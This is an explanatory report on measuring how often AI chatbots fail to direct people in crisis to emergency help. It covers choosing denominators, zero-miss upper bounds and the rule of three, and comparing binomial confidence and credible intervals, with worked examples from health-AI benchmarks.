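# Measuring missed-escalation rates with small sets of test conversations: confidence intervals, sample size and reporting

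## What is a missed-escalation rate, and what should it be divided by?

A missed escalation happens when an AI system should have directed a person to human or emergency help and did not. These systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, including general assistants, health-information tools and companion apps that people write to when they are ill, frightened or suicidal. Information or a sympathetic reply is enough in most of these conversations, but in a few the person needs an ambulance, a crisis line or a doctor that same day.

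Developers and researchers estimate how often a system misses an escalation by running it through test conversations and counting the misses. Realistic conversations take time to write, and an expert has to decide what the right response to each would have been, so the tests are often small, perhaps with only a few dozen relevant conversations. Even if such a test finds no misses, or a miss rate of 5%, the true rate could be much higher. We can calculate how much higher it could plausibly be, but only after deciding what counts as a miss and which conversations belong in the denominator.

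### Missed escalation and over-escalation

*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard test set with a scoring rule) for mental-health chatbots. It defines crisis escalation as the move from regular support to urgent intervention or referral once a risk threshold is met. This move can take several forms in a deployed product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may suggest contacting emergency services, a crisis helpline, a mental health professional or someone the user trusts.

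The threshold is harder to define. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) uses "mental health crisis" for acute, time-sensitive states of severe distress or elevated risk that may require urgent support. Because "may" leaves open whether a particular case requires that support, a test needs a yes-or-no reference label for every conversation, fixed in advance, for whether the system should direct the person to human or emergency help. A conversation labelled "yes" is an escalation-required conversation.

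Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has slept badly since his divorce, and it gives him sensible advice about screens and caffeine. A few messages later, he mentions that his sister has taken his dog for good and says he feels calmer than he has in months. Then he pastes in a letter telling his teenage daughter where the insurance papers are, and asks for help making it sound less sad. The chatbot tightens the prose and compliments him on the letter's warmth.

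None of the man's messages mentions suicide, and each reply looks helpful when read with only the message before it. But the whole conversation shows that he is putting his affairs in order, and the chatbot should have asked him about suicide and given him a crisis line. Its failure to do so is a missed escalation. A grader who scored the replies one at a time could easily pass them all.

OpenAI calls recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time a difficult, long-term challenge. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT's safeguards can also become less reliable in long interactions. It may point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that goes against those safeguards many messages later. A hotline number in the third reply therefore does not show that the system handled the conversation safely. The sensible unit is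 the whole conversation, with one verdict for each. Before seeing any results, the testers should write a scoring rule that specifies by what point the escalation must come and whether a later reply can undo it.

Over-escalation is the opposite error, in which the system sends someone to crisis or emergency help they don't need. For example, a student writes that her thesis is killing her and asks for a plan for the week, and the system replies with only a suicide hotline. One such reply is a nuisance, but if it happens constantly, people may learn to ignore the hotline. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, commenting on a study he was not involved in, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that language models are least safe at the clinical extremes, where judgment separates "missed emergencies from needless alarm". Because a system can avoid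 every missed emergency by escalating every conversation, a miss rate means little unless the over-escalation rate is reported with it.

### Dividing by 40 or by 120

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A developer has 120 test conversations, of which 40 require escalation and 80 do not, according to the reference labels. The developer tests two versions of a system on the full set. Version A escalates in all 40 conversations that require it, while Version B escalates in 38 and misses two.

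The missed-escalation rate is the number of missed escalations divided by the number of escalation-required conversations. It is 0/40, or 0%, for version A and 2/40, or 5%, for version B. Dividing version B's two misses by all 120 conversations in the set would give 1.7%, which would make version B look safer by cutting the reported rate to a third.

Both calculations are correct, but the 1.7% is not a missed-escalation rate. Its denominator includes 80 conversations with nothing to escalate, where Version B could not have missed an escalation. Adding 280 chats about recipes and holiday plans to the test would lower the figure to 2/400, or 0.5%, even though Version B would be exactly as likely as before to fail a person in crisis.

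In medical statistics, the missed-escalation rate is the false-negative rate, or one minus the sensitivity. The over-escalation rate is the false-positive rate, and its denominator is the number of conversations that did not require escalation, 80 in the example. The same reasoning applies to live products. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, divides failures by the number of sessions in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

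The share of *all* conversations that end in a missed escalation is also useful, but it depends on how common crises are among real users. This frequency cannot be estimated from a test set in which the developer made every third conversation a crisis.

### What the 5% is an estimate of

Version B's 5% is a point estimate, the rate observed in this test. The developer wants to know the true rate, which is the share version B would miss across all conversations of the kind the 40 came from.

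The usual link between the two is the binomial model. Assume that every escalation-required conversation ends in a miss with the same probability *p*, and that the result of one conversation carries no information about the result of another. The probability of exactly *k* misses in *n* conversations is then

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the probability of one particular pattern of *k* misses and *n* − *k* successes. The bracket is the number of these patterns, which is 780 for two misses among 40 conversations.

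If *p* is 5%, the system misses two of 40 conversations on average, but it misses exactly two in only 28% of tests. It misses none, which is version A's result, in 13% of tests, and four or more in 14%. So two developers could test the same system on 40 fresh conversations each, and one could honestly report 0% while the other reported 10%. A worse system can also look like version B, since one with a true rate of 10% misses two or fewer in 22% of tests.

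A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure designed to produce ranges that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the procedure over many tests, not the chance that this one range is right. Different procedures give noticeably different ranges when misses are few, so the formulas have their own section.

Statistical power is the probability, before a test is run, that it will detect a failure rate, or a difference between systems, of a stated size. If detecting a failure rate means seeing at least one miss, a test of 40 escalation-required conversations has 87% power against a true rate of 5%, but only 33% against a true rate of 1%. A developer whose system has a 1% failure rate would therefore see no misses in about two out of three runs of this test.

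All of these figures rest on the model's assumptions, and real tests tend to strain them:

- Every result must be a plain yes or no. Xiong and colleagues have a language model rate crisis responses on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate, and scores like these turn into a miss rate only after somebody picks a cut-off.
- Conversations obviously differ in difficulty. This does no harm if the testers drew them independently and at random from a larger pool, because *p* is then the average over the pool. Hand-written test sets usually have no such pool. The "true rate" then refers to further conversations that the same people might have written in the same way, and it may be a poor guide to users who express themselves differently.
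- Independence fails when ten conversations are variants of one template, or when the developer runs each conversation ten times and counts every run as new. A later section works out what that costs.
- The verdicts have to be correct. With rates this low, a couple of grading mistakes can double the result or wipe it out.

Shared templates usually make a binomial interval too narrow, and grading mistakes can shift it away from the true rate. The binomial model is still the place to start, because it gives roughly the least uncertainty you can expect.

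### How few crisis conversations the tests contain

Forty is a fair number to use in the example. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to sort 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks by topic. They found 73 on suicidal ideation and 36 on self-harm, together under 0.7% of the total. Most of these came from posts on a medical forum. The newest group of benchmarks, which combines simulated dialogues with questions about data from wearable devices, had nine queries on suicidal ideation and five on self-harm. Across all six benchmarks, 91.9% of the queries were single messages.

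Fourteen queries can establish very little. If all 14 required escalation, a system with a true miss rate of 5% would still miss none of them about half the time. The counts also cover only explicit mentions, so they would probably leave out someone who never uses the word suicide. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that these benchmarks offer almost no evidence about whether models do worse in crises.

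Test sets built around crises contain more crisis conversations, though fewer than their total size suggests. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) pushed language models towards harmful behaviour by altering their internal activations, then tracked how the replies changed over the course of a conversation. They used 112 conversations of 20 turns each, 50 of which involved no crisis. Of the other 62, 26 were on suicidal ideation, 19 on anxiety crises, 16 on substance abuse or withdrawal, and one on self-harm.

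Chia and colleagues scored each turn separately, which is reasonable for their purpose of tracking quality from turn to turn and yields 2,240 scores per model. For a missed-escalation rate, the denominator is at most 62, and probably lower, since not every panic attack calls for outside help. A single miss would move the rate for suicidal ideation by almost four percentage points, and the rate for self-harm can only be 0% or 100%.

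Each "conversation" is also a message that somebody wrote in one go, split so that each turn is one sentence. The user's next line therefore cannot react to the model's reply, and a set like this will not catch a system that talks someone out of seeking help.

### Real denominators in MedSafe-Dx

*MedSafe-Dx (v0)* (Van Oyen and Mirza-Haq, 2026) presents a benchmark for language models that help clinicians with diagnosis, developed by Cortico Health Technologies, a clinical software company. The main test set has 250 cases, each a synthetic patient from a public dataset called DDXPlus. The model gives one response per case, so failures that build up over several messages cannot occur. "Escalation" means flagging the patient to a clinician. The counting problems are the same as in a conversation test, though, and the company published counts detailed enough to use as a worked example.

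Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)* give results from January 2026 for eleven models on 250 cases, of which 156 require escalation. The company's *MedSafe-Dx Case Breakdown Analysis* reports Claude Haiku 4.5's 11 misses as 4.4% in a table that divides by all 250 cases and as 7.1% in a table that divides by the 156 that require escalation. GPT-5.2's five misses appear as 2.0% and 3.2%. Both tables use the column heading "Missed Esc".

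The denominator of 156 depends on how cases are labelled. A case required escalation if any of the patient's top three possible diagnoses was severe. The leading diagnosis was severe in 80 cases, and only the second or third was severe in the other 76. All five of GPT-5.2's misses were among those 76, so if the rule had counted only the leading diagnosis, the same answers would have produced 0/80 instead of 5/156.

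The larger trouble comes from answers that nobody can score, because they are blank, cut off or in the wrong format. The tables count misses both ways:

| Model | Missed, unusable outputs not counted as misses | Missed, unusable outputs counted as misses | Over-escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5/156 (3.2%) | 5/156 (3.2%) | 67/94 (71.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3/156 (1.9%) | 15/156 (9.6%) | 69/94 (73.4%) |
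| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9/156 (5.8%) | 50/156 (32.1%) | 38/94 (40.4%) |

GPT-4o-mini has the lowest miss rate of the eleven models in the first column, but it drops to fifth when its 12 unusable answers count as misses. Under the same change, Gemini 3 Pro Preview falls from a tie for fourth to last. Sampling error does not explain shifts of this size. Cortico Health Technologies gives GPT-4o-mini a 95% interval of 0.7% to 5.5% when unusable answers don't count as misses and 5.9% to 15.3% when they do, and the two ranges do not overlap. An interval measures the uncertainty that comes from having only 156 cases, and doesn't correct for a questionable choice of what to count.

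The second rule is the right one for a missed-escalation rate, because a system that produced nothing usable when escalation was required did not escalate. A blank may come from a fault in the testing software, such as a dropped connection, which should not count against the model. Rerunning the case and reporting how often this was necessary solves that problem. Deleting unusable answers from both the numerator and the denominator is worse than either column. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would then score 9/115, or 7.8%, and each system's denominator would depend on how often it failed to answer.

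Some evidence suggests that blank replies are not random. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support in language models, recorded blank replies in up to 7.5% of task attempts by one model, Anthropic's Fable 5, and three independent runs produced no reply to any of 46 persistently blank tasks. In multi-turn tests, the software passed each blank reply on as part of the conversation history, and the turn after a blank was also blank 84.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% otherwise. *DistressBench* therefore treats 7.5% as an upper limit on the per-attempt rate. Scoring each conversation once at least keeps consecutive blanks from counting as several misses.

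With unusable outputs counted, GPT-5.2 misses fewer escalations than any other model in the January results. But the last column of the table shows that it also escalates 67 of the 94 patients who, by the labels, did not need it. In total it escalates 218 of 250 patients, or 87%. A program that escalated everyone would miss 0/156 and over-escalate 94/94, and GPT-5.2's results are uncomfortably close to that. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a lower over-escalation rate, 40.4%, partly because about a quarter of its answers to those 94 cases were also unusable, and an unusable answer cannot count as an over-escalation.

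In the same tables, two subgroup headings give the number of cases as 63 (escalation required) and 37 (not required), but the counts underneath are out of 156 and 94. The headings add up to 100, so they are probably left over from the project's 100-case test set. The percentages support the larger numbers. For example, GPT-5.2 has a pass rate of 98.8% under a severity heading that gives 29 cases. That rate fits 79 of 80, but 28 of 29 is 96.6% and 29 of 29 is 100%. Without the printed fractions, a reader could easily have computed an interval from 63 cases, which would be far too wide.

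The January labels also have problems. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), released on 1 October, replaces them after an audit of 150 cases. The old labels disagreed with a new reference on 37 of the 142 cases that the reference could decide. They had labelled one case benign even though the patient had anaemia and black stools and was taking a blood thinner. Some of GPT-5.2's 67 over-escalations may therefore have been correct. The new reference should also be treated with some caution, because AI models wrote it, including models that the benchmark ranks.

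In the new version, escalation means that the clinician should act beyond routine care at this visit, for instance by making a same-day referral or ordering a test that the surgery cannot do. The company divides misses by the 640 serious cases and over-escalations by the 260 benign ones. It scores an unreadable answer as routine care, so an unreadable answer on a serious case counts as a miss. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 miss nearly the same share of serious cases (1.9% and 2.0%), but they over-escalate 27.7% and 40.4% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 over-escalates less than either, at 16.9%, but misses 15.0% of the serious cases.

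To rank models, Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* gives seven penalty points for a missed escalation and one for an over-escalation. The company took this ratio from the triage literature and calls it provisional. A clinic short of staff and a suicide-prevention charity might reasonably want different ratios, and each can apply its own if a report gives both the missed-escalation and over-escalation rates with their denominators.

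## What does a test with no missed escalations show?

Version A escalated in all 40 conversations that required it, so the point estimate of its missed-escalation rate is 0%. The true rate could still be above zero, but the result puts an upper limit on it, because a system that often misses escalations would be very unlikely to escalate in all 40.

### The upper bound from zero misses

Under the binomial model, a system with a true missed-escalation rate of *p* handles any one conversation correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The second probability shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it has fallen to 5%:

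(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 conversations, 0.05^(1/40) is 0.928, so the bound is 7.2%. Version A's perfect score is therefore compatible with missing about one escalation in fourteen.

As with a confidence interval, the 95% describes the procedure. It does not mean that version A's missed-escalation rate has a 95% chance of being below 7.2%. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution, introduced below.

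A finite test with no missed escalations can support the claim that the miss rate is below some small stated value, but it can never show that the rate is exactly zero. In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, Chang (2026) argues this for yes-or-no results that arrive one at a time.

### How often an unsafe system gets a clean result

The same formula gives the chance that a system with a known miss rate passes a test of 40 conversations. That chance is 66.9% if the system misses 1% of escalations, 44.6% if it misses 2%, 12.9% if it misses 5%, and 1.5% if it misses 10%.

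So 0/40 is decent evidence that a system isn't very bad, but poor evidence that it is very good. A system that misses 1% of escalations is only one and a half times as likely to produce this result as one that misses 2%. For a service with 10,000 crisis conversations a year, those rates mean 100 and 200 missed escalations.

These percentages apply to a single test of a size fixed in advance. Suppose a developer tests five candidate versions, each with a true rate of 5%, and releases one that scores 0/40. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version scores 0/40 is about 50%. The released version's report would look exactly like version A's.

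Restarting the count has a similar effect. A tester might keep adding conversations, go back to zero after every miss, and stop at the first run of 40 without one. With a limit of 120 conversations, a system that misses 5% will produce such a run 58% of the time. The formula for the bound does not apply here, because when the test ends depends on the results. For testers who want to look at results as they arrive, Chang recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals built so that all of them contain the true rate at once with, say, 95% probability. The tester can then stop at any time, but the intervals have to be wider to allow for this.

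Requiring zero misses also fails many systems that are good enough. Chang works through a rule for declaring a rate below 1% if the first 299 trials contain no event. When the true rate is exactly 1%, the rule leads to a false declaration in just under 5% of tests, as intended. But when the true rate is 0.5%, it leads to the correct declaration in only 22% of tests. A miss in such a test therefore doesn't prove that the system is over the limit. A later section covers how to choose *n* with this in mind.

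### The rule of three

A shortcut called the "rule of three" gives nearly the same bound without a calculator. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*. For version A, this is 3/40, or 7.5%.

Both approximations push the answer up, so the rule always overstates the exact bound. The error matters only in very small tests:

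| Conversations, none missed | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

With two conversations, the rule gives an impossible 150%. It applies only to tests with no misses, so it cannot be used for version B. Like the exact formula, it also assumes that the conversations are independent, so 3/40 is not justified for forty variants of one script.

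The rule became widely known through *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They called a result with no events a zero numerator. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record so far, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatality. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also cites a 1981 note by T. A. Louis for the rule.

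Hanley and Lippman-Hand describe a case, retold by Winkler and colleagues, in which radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients and no reactions. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, 167 patients would have no reactions 78% of the time, so the report gives almost no reason to switch.

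*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The rule of three gave upper limits for the rate of these injuries from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. One of the papers had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendicitis, and Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements "premature or even irresponsible" when they rested on single studies.

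Crisis tests for chatbots are often too small to rule out a high missed-escalation rate. Rajkomar and colleagues counted 14 suicide and self-harm queries in the newest health benchmarks. Even if all 14 required escalation and a chatbot missed none, the exact upper bound on its missed-escalation rate would be 19%.

### Why some software gives 8.8%

Many statistics programs would report version A's result as an interval from 0% to 8.8%. The upper end comes from the same equation with 0.025 in place of 0.05, because an exact two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no misses, the lower end is 0% and the true rate cannot be below it, so only the 2.5% at the upper end remains. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero*, a page in a software manual, warns that the interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence in this case.

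Both numbers are correct, but they support different claims. The 7.2% supports the one-sided claim that, at 95% confidence, version A misses no more than 7.2% of escalations. Safety claims usually take this form because a miss rate lower than stated is not a safety problem. The 8.8% belongs in a table or chart that shows two-sided intervals for several versions, where version A's interval should use the same method as version B's.

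The developer has to choose between a two-sided interval and a one-sided bound before seeing the result. Someone who normally reports two-sided intervals but switches to the one-sided bound whenever the count is zero gets a lower upper limit in those cases. For some true rates, the ranges reported this way would exclude the true value in just over 7% of tests of this size, even though each is labelled 95%.

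The bound also depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that estimates how many database records match a written criterion, such as "stopped metformin because blood sugar stayed high". The system draws a random sample of up to 1,000 records and scores them with a fast classifier. When no record in the sample reaches the classifier's threshold, the system estimates zero matches and needs an upper limit on how many matches the sample could have missed.

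Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues solve (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.10, where *r* is the share of matching records, and get a limit of about 2.303/*n*. They call this the rule of three at the 90% level. Applied to version A, it would lower the exact bound from 7.2% to 5.6%, but only because the tester would accept a 10% risk of error instead of 5%. Version A would be no safer. The label "90%" can also mislead because, as the paper states, SignalCount's ordinary 90% intervals aim for a 5% error on each side, while the bound for a sample with no matching records puts the whole 10% on the upper side.

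When no record in the sample reaches the threshold, SignalCount never sets the upper limit below 1%, although the formula alone would give 0.23% for a sample of 1,000. The higher limit is sensible because the formula assumes that the classifier recognises every match. In the main study, an average of 0.42% of the records it scored below the threshold, taken over many criteria, were matches according to the full production system, which is already more than 0.23%. The reliability of a zero count therefore depends on how well the classifier recognises matches, or, in a test for missed escalations, on how well the grader recognises those.

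In one part of the evaluation, the bound for empty samples applied seven times and held every time. This is also a small test with no failures, so by the exact formula, the bound's failure rate could still be as high as 35%.

### What a prior distribution does to a zero

A credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, does let the analyst state the probability that version A's true rate is below some value. The analyst first chooses a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test. The analyst then multiplies the prior by (1 − *p*)^40, the probability of version A's result if the true rate is *p*, and rescales to get the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is after the test.

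Analysts usually use a beta prior, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Forty conversations without a miss leave *a* unchanged and add 40 to *b*. Winkler and colleagues explain the prior as equivalent to imaginary earlier data with *a* events in *a* + *b* trials.

When an analyst has no particular information, there are two popular choices:

- The uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1 and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 0/40, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds *p* is (1 − *p*)^41. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of 7.0%. The calculation is the exact bound with one extra conversation, which is why the two answers nearly agree.
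- The Jeffreys prior has *a* = *b* = 0.5. Harold Jeffreys designed it so that an analyst reaches the same conclusions whether they work with the rate or with some transformation of it, such as the odds. Its density piles up near 0% and near 100%. It puts 14% of its probability on rates below 5%, compared with 5% for the uniform prior. After 0/40, the upper limit is about 4.7%.

Two analysts could therefore report upper limits of 7.0% and 4.7% from the same 40 conversations, and both could describe their prior as non-informative. Winkler and colleagues show that shrinking *a* and *b* together towards zero brings the upper limit arbitrarily close to 0%.

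The test cannot show which prior is right. A system with a true rate of 0.1% scores 0/40 in 96% of tests, and one with a true rate of 0.5% does so in 82%, so the result barely distinguishes them. The posterior therefore divides its probability among very low rates mostly as the prior did. A longer run of results with no misses lowers both limits, but the uniform limit stays about one and a half times the Jeffreys limit. Choosing the prior that best predicted the result doesn't help either, because that would be a prior that was certain the rate was zero.

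Both priors also put half of their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe of a chatbot trained to escalate. Winkler and colleagues make the same objection for medical risks and recommend an informative prior, which expresses what people already know. For the new contrast agent, they suppose an expected risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% by the rule of three.

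A drop that large should worry anyone who relies on it. The beta distribution that fits the two assumptions has *a* = 0.042 and puts more than half its probability on a risk below one in a hundred million. A radiologist could accept both assumptions without believing that the risk is probably that low. For a chatbot, an informative prior might reasonably draw on earlier versions that handled similar conversations. But updates can make a system worse, and the developer who picks the prior usually wants a low number. Such a limit is hard to judge unless the prior and its source appear next to it.

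Winkler and colleagues have a stronger case against using an upper bound as a best estimate. One of them, Smith, had a newborn daughter who tested positive in an experimental screening programme for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. Hers was the programme's first positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-positive rate were zero, she would certainly have the disorder. Using the average of their posterior distribution for that rate makes the probability about 5%. Using the rule of three's upper bound seems more cautious, but it lowers the probability to about 2% and so risks understating the danger to the child.

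*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism and can make comparisons between interventions incoherent. Comparisons with version A can go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developer considers replacing it with a cheaper model that is known from long use to miss 4% of escalations. If the developer uses the upper bound of 7.2% as version A's rate, the replacement looks like an improvement. But the posterior average for version A is 2.4% with the uniform prior and 1.2% with the Jeffreys prior, so the switch would probably mean more missed escalations.

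## How should the interval be computed when a few escalations were missed?

Version B missed two of its 40 escalations, so the formula for a test with no misses no longer applies. Several other methods can be used, but their results differ. The upper end of a 95% interval for 2/40 is 11.8% by one method and 17.4% by another. The lowest figure comes from the method most people learn first, which is a bad choice for rare failures.

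### The textbook formula

If a system's true missed-escalation rate is *p*, the observed rate in a test of *n* conversations varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The textbook method puts the observed rate, written p̂, in place of the unknown *p*. It then assumes that observed rates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which 95% of values fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre:

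p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For version B, p̂ is 0.05 and the square root is 0.0345, so the interval is 5% plus or minus 6.8 percentage points, or −1.8% to 11.8%. Statisticians call this the Wald interval. Papers on AI testing often call it the CLT interval, because the central limit theorem justifies using the bell curve when the sample is large.

With 40 conversations, the formula gives a lower end below zero, which is impossible for a miss rate, whenever the system misses one, two or three escalations. Cutting the interval off at zero doesn't correct the upper end, which is too low. With two misses, the interval excludes a true rate of 12%, yet a system with that rate would miss two or fewer of 40 escalations in 13% of tests.

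The formula fails for version A. With no misses, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 40 conversations can't prove that the system never misses an escalation. For a system with one miss in 40, the formula gives an upper end of 7.3%, which is lower than the 8.8% that the exact method gives for no misses.

### Better intervals for version B

In 1927, Edwin Wilson proposed a small change with a large effect. His method leaves the unknown *p* in the standard deviation and finds every value of *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations. For version B, the two ends of this range solve

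(p − 0.05)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/40

This is a quadratic equation, and its solutions are 1.4% and 16.5%. For *x* misses in *n* conversations, with *z* = 1.96, the general solution is

[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

The centre of the Wilson interval is 8.9%, well above the observed 5%. Adding about two misses and two successful escalations to version B's results would give the same rate. To compute the Agresti–Coull interval, the tester makes this addition and then applies the textbook formula, which gives 0.5% to 17.4%.

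The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the "exact" interval, does without the bell curve and uses the binomial formula directly. Its upper end is the true rate at which a system would have only a 2.5% chance of missing two escalations or fewer:

(1 − p)^40 + 40p(1 − p)^39 + 780p²(1 − p)^38 = 0.025

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two misses, and the solution, 16.9%, is the upper end of the interval. The lower end, 0.6%, is the rate at which a system would have a 2.5% chance of missing two or more escalations. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x) gives the upper end and BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1) gives the lower end.

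For a credible interval, version B's result adds 2 to the prior's *a* and 38 to its *b*, so the uniform prior becomes a beta distribution with *a* = 3 and *b* = 39. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves an interval of 1.5% to 16.5%, almost the same as Wilson's. The Jeffreys prior gives *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 38.5, and an interval of 1.1% to 15.1%.

| Method | Version A (0/40) | Version B (2/40) |
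|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.8% to 11.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | −1.7% to 10.4% | 0.5% to 17.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| Credible, uniform prior | 0.06% to 8.6% | 1.5% to 16.5% |
| Credible, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 6.0% | 1.1% to 15.1% |

The choice of prior matters less for version B than for version A, because two observed misses give much more information about the rate than none. The uniform-prior interval for version A starts at 0.06%, so it excludes a miss rate of zero even though version A missed no escalations in the test. This is because the calculation always cuts 2.5% of the posterior probability from the lower end. The Jeffreys interval in the table avoids the problem by setting the lower end to zero when there are no misses, and an analyst who uses the uniform prior should do the same.

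### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true rate over repeated samples. A test of 40 conversations has only 41 possible counts of missed escalations, so we can calculate coverage without a simulation. Suppose the true rate is 5%. The normal interval contains 5% if the system misses between one and six escalations, which happens in 87% of tests. With seven or more misses, the interval starts above 5%. With no misses, the interval contains only 0%, and these tests account for nearly all of the cases where it fails to contain the true rate.

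The lower the true rate, the more often a test finds no misses, and the worse the normal interval does. This table gives the coverage of four nominal 95% intervals for 40 conversations:

| True rate | Normal | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1% | 92% | 97% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 87% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 2% | 55% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 1% | 33% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.44% | 16% | 84% | 99% | 99% |

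The uniform-prior interval has the same coverage as Wilson's at all five rates.

The Wilson interval's coverage drops to 84% at a true miss rate of 0.44%. A system with that rate misses at least one escalation in 16% of tests, and the Wilson interval for a single miss starts just above 0.44%, so in those tests the interval makes the system look slightly worse than it is. The Jeffreys interval's dip in coverage at a true rate of 6.1% is more worrying because it makes the system look safer than it is. A system with that rate misses none in 8% of tests, and the Jeffreys interval for 0/40 ends at 6.0%.

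Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, describe both dips and propose a fix for each. For the Jeffreys interval, they use the exact interval's upper limit when there are no misses, which raises the limit for version A from 6.0% to 8.8%. For the Wilson interval, they reduce the lower limit when there are only one or two misses. A larger test moves the Wilson dip to a lower true rate, but coverage there stays near 84%.

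Brown and colleagues wrote the paper mainly to warn against the normal interval. They show that its coverage can get worse as the sample grows. With a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. This happens because the upper end of the interval for a single failure is about 2.96/*n*, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 trials. The interval then misses the true rate whenever a sample has exactly one failure, as about 15% of samples do.

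Brown and colleagues looked at 11 popular textbooks and found conditions for using the normal interval, such as *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) both being at least 5, or at least 10. A test of 40 conversations has at least five expected misses only if the true rate is 12.5% or more, so a developer who required five would rarely use the normal interval for missed escalations. But the developer can't check the condition, because *p* is unknown. Brown and colleagues also show that even when the expected count is at least 5, coverage can fall to 87.5% or lower, including in very large samples.

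### The bootstrap has the same fault

Many analysts use the bootstrap when they don't trust a formula. A program draws 40 results at random from the 40 observed, putting each back before the next draw, and calculates the miss rate. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the rates. For version B, that range is 0% to 12.5%, which is close to the normal interval with its negative part cut off.

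For version A, the program draws from 40 successful escalations. Every draw is a success, so all 10,000 rates are zero and the interval again runs from 0% to 0%. More repetitions can't change this, because resampling never produces a miss when the original test had none. At a true rate of 2%, 45% of tests with 40 conversations contain no misses, so the bootstrap's coverage cannot exceed 55%.

### Two simulation studies of AI tests

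Both faults appear in simulations of language-model tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of questions, yet several recent works on model testing recommend or use the normal interval. On a real tool-use test with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

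For independent questions, they drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

The normal interval and the bootstrap both contained the true value less often than stated. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the credible interval with a uniform prior came close to the stated level at all sample sizes, while Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of the first two, and both take only a few lines of Python.

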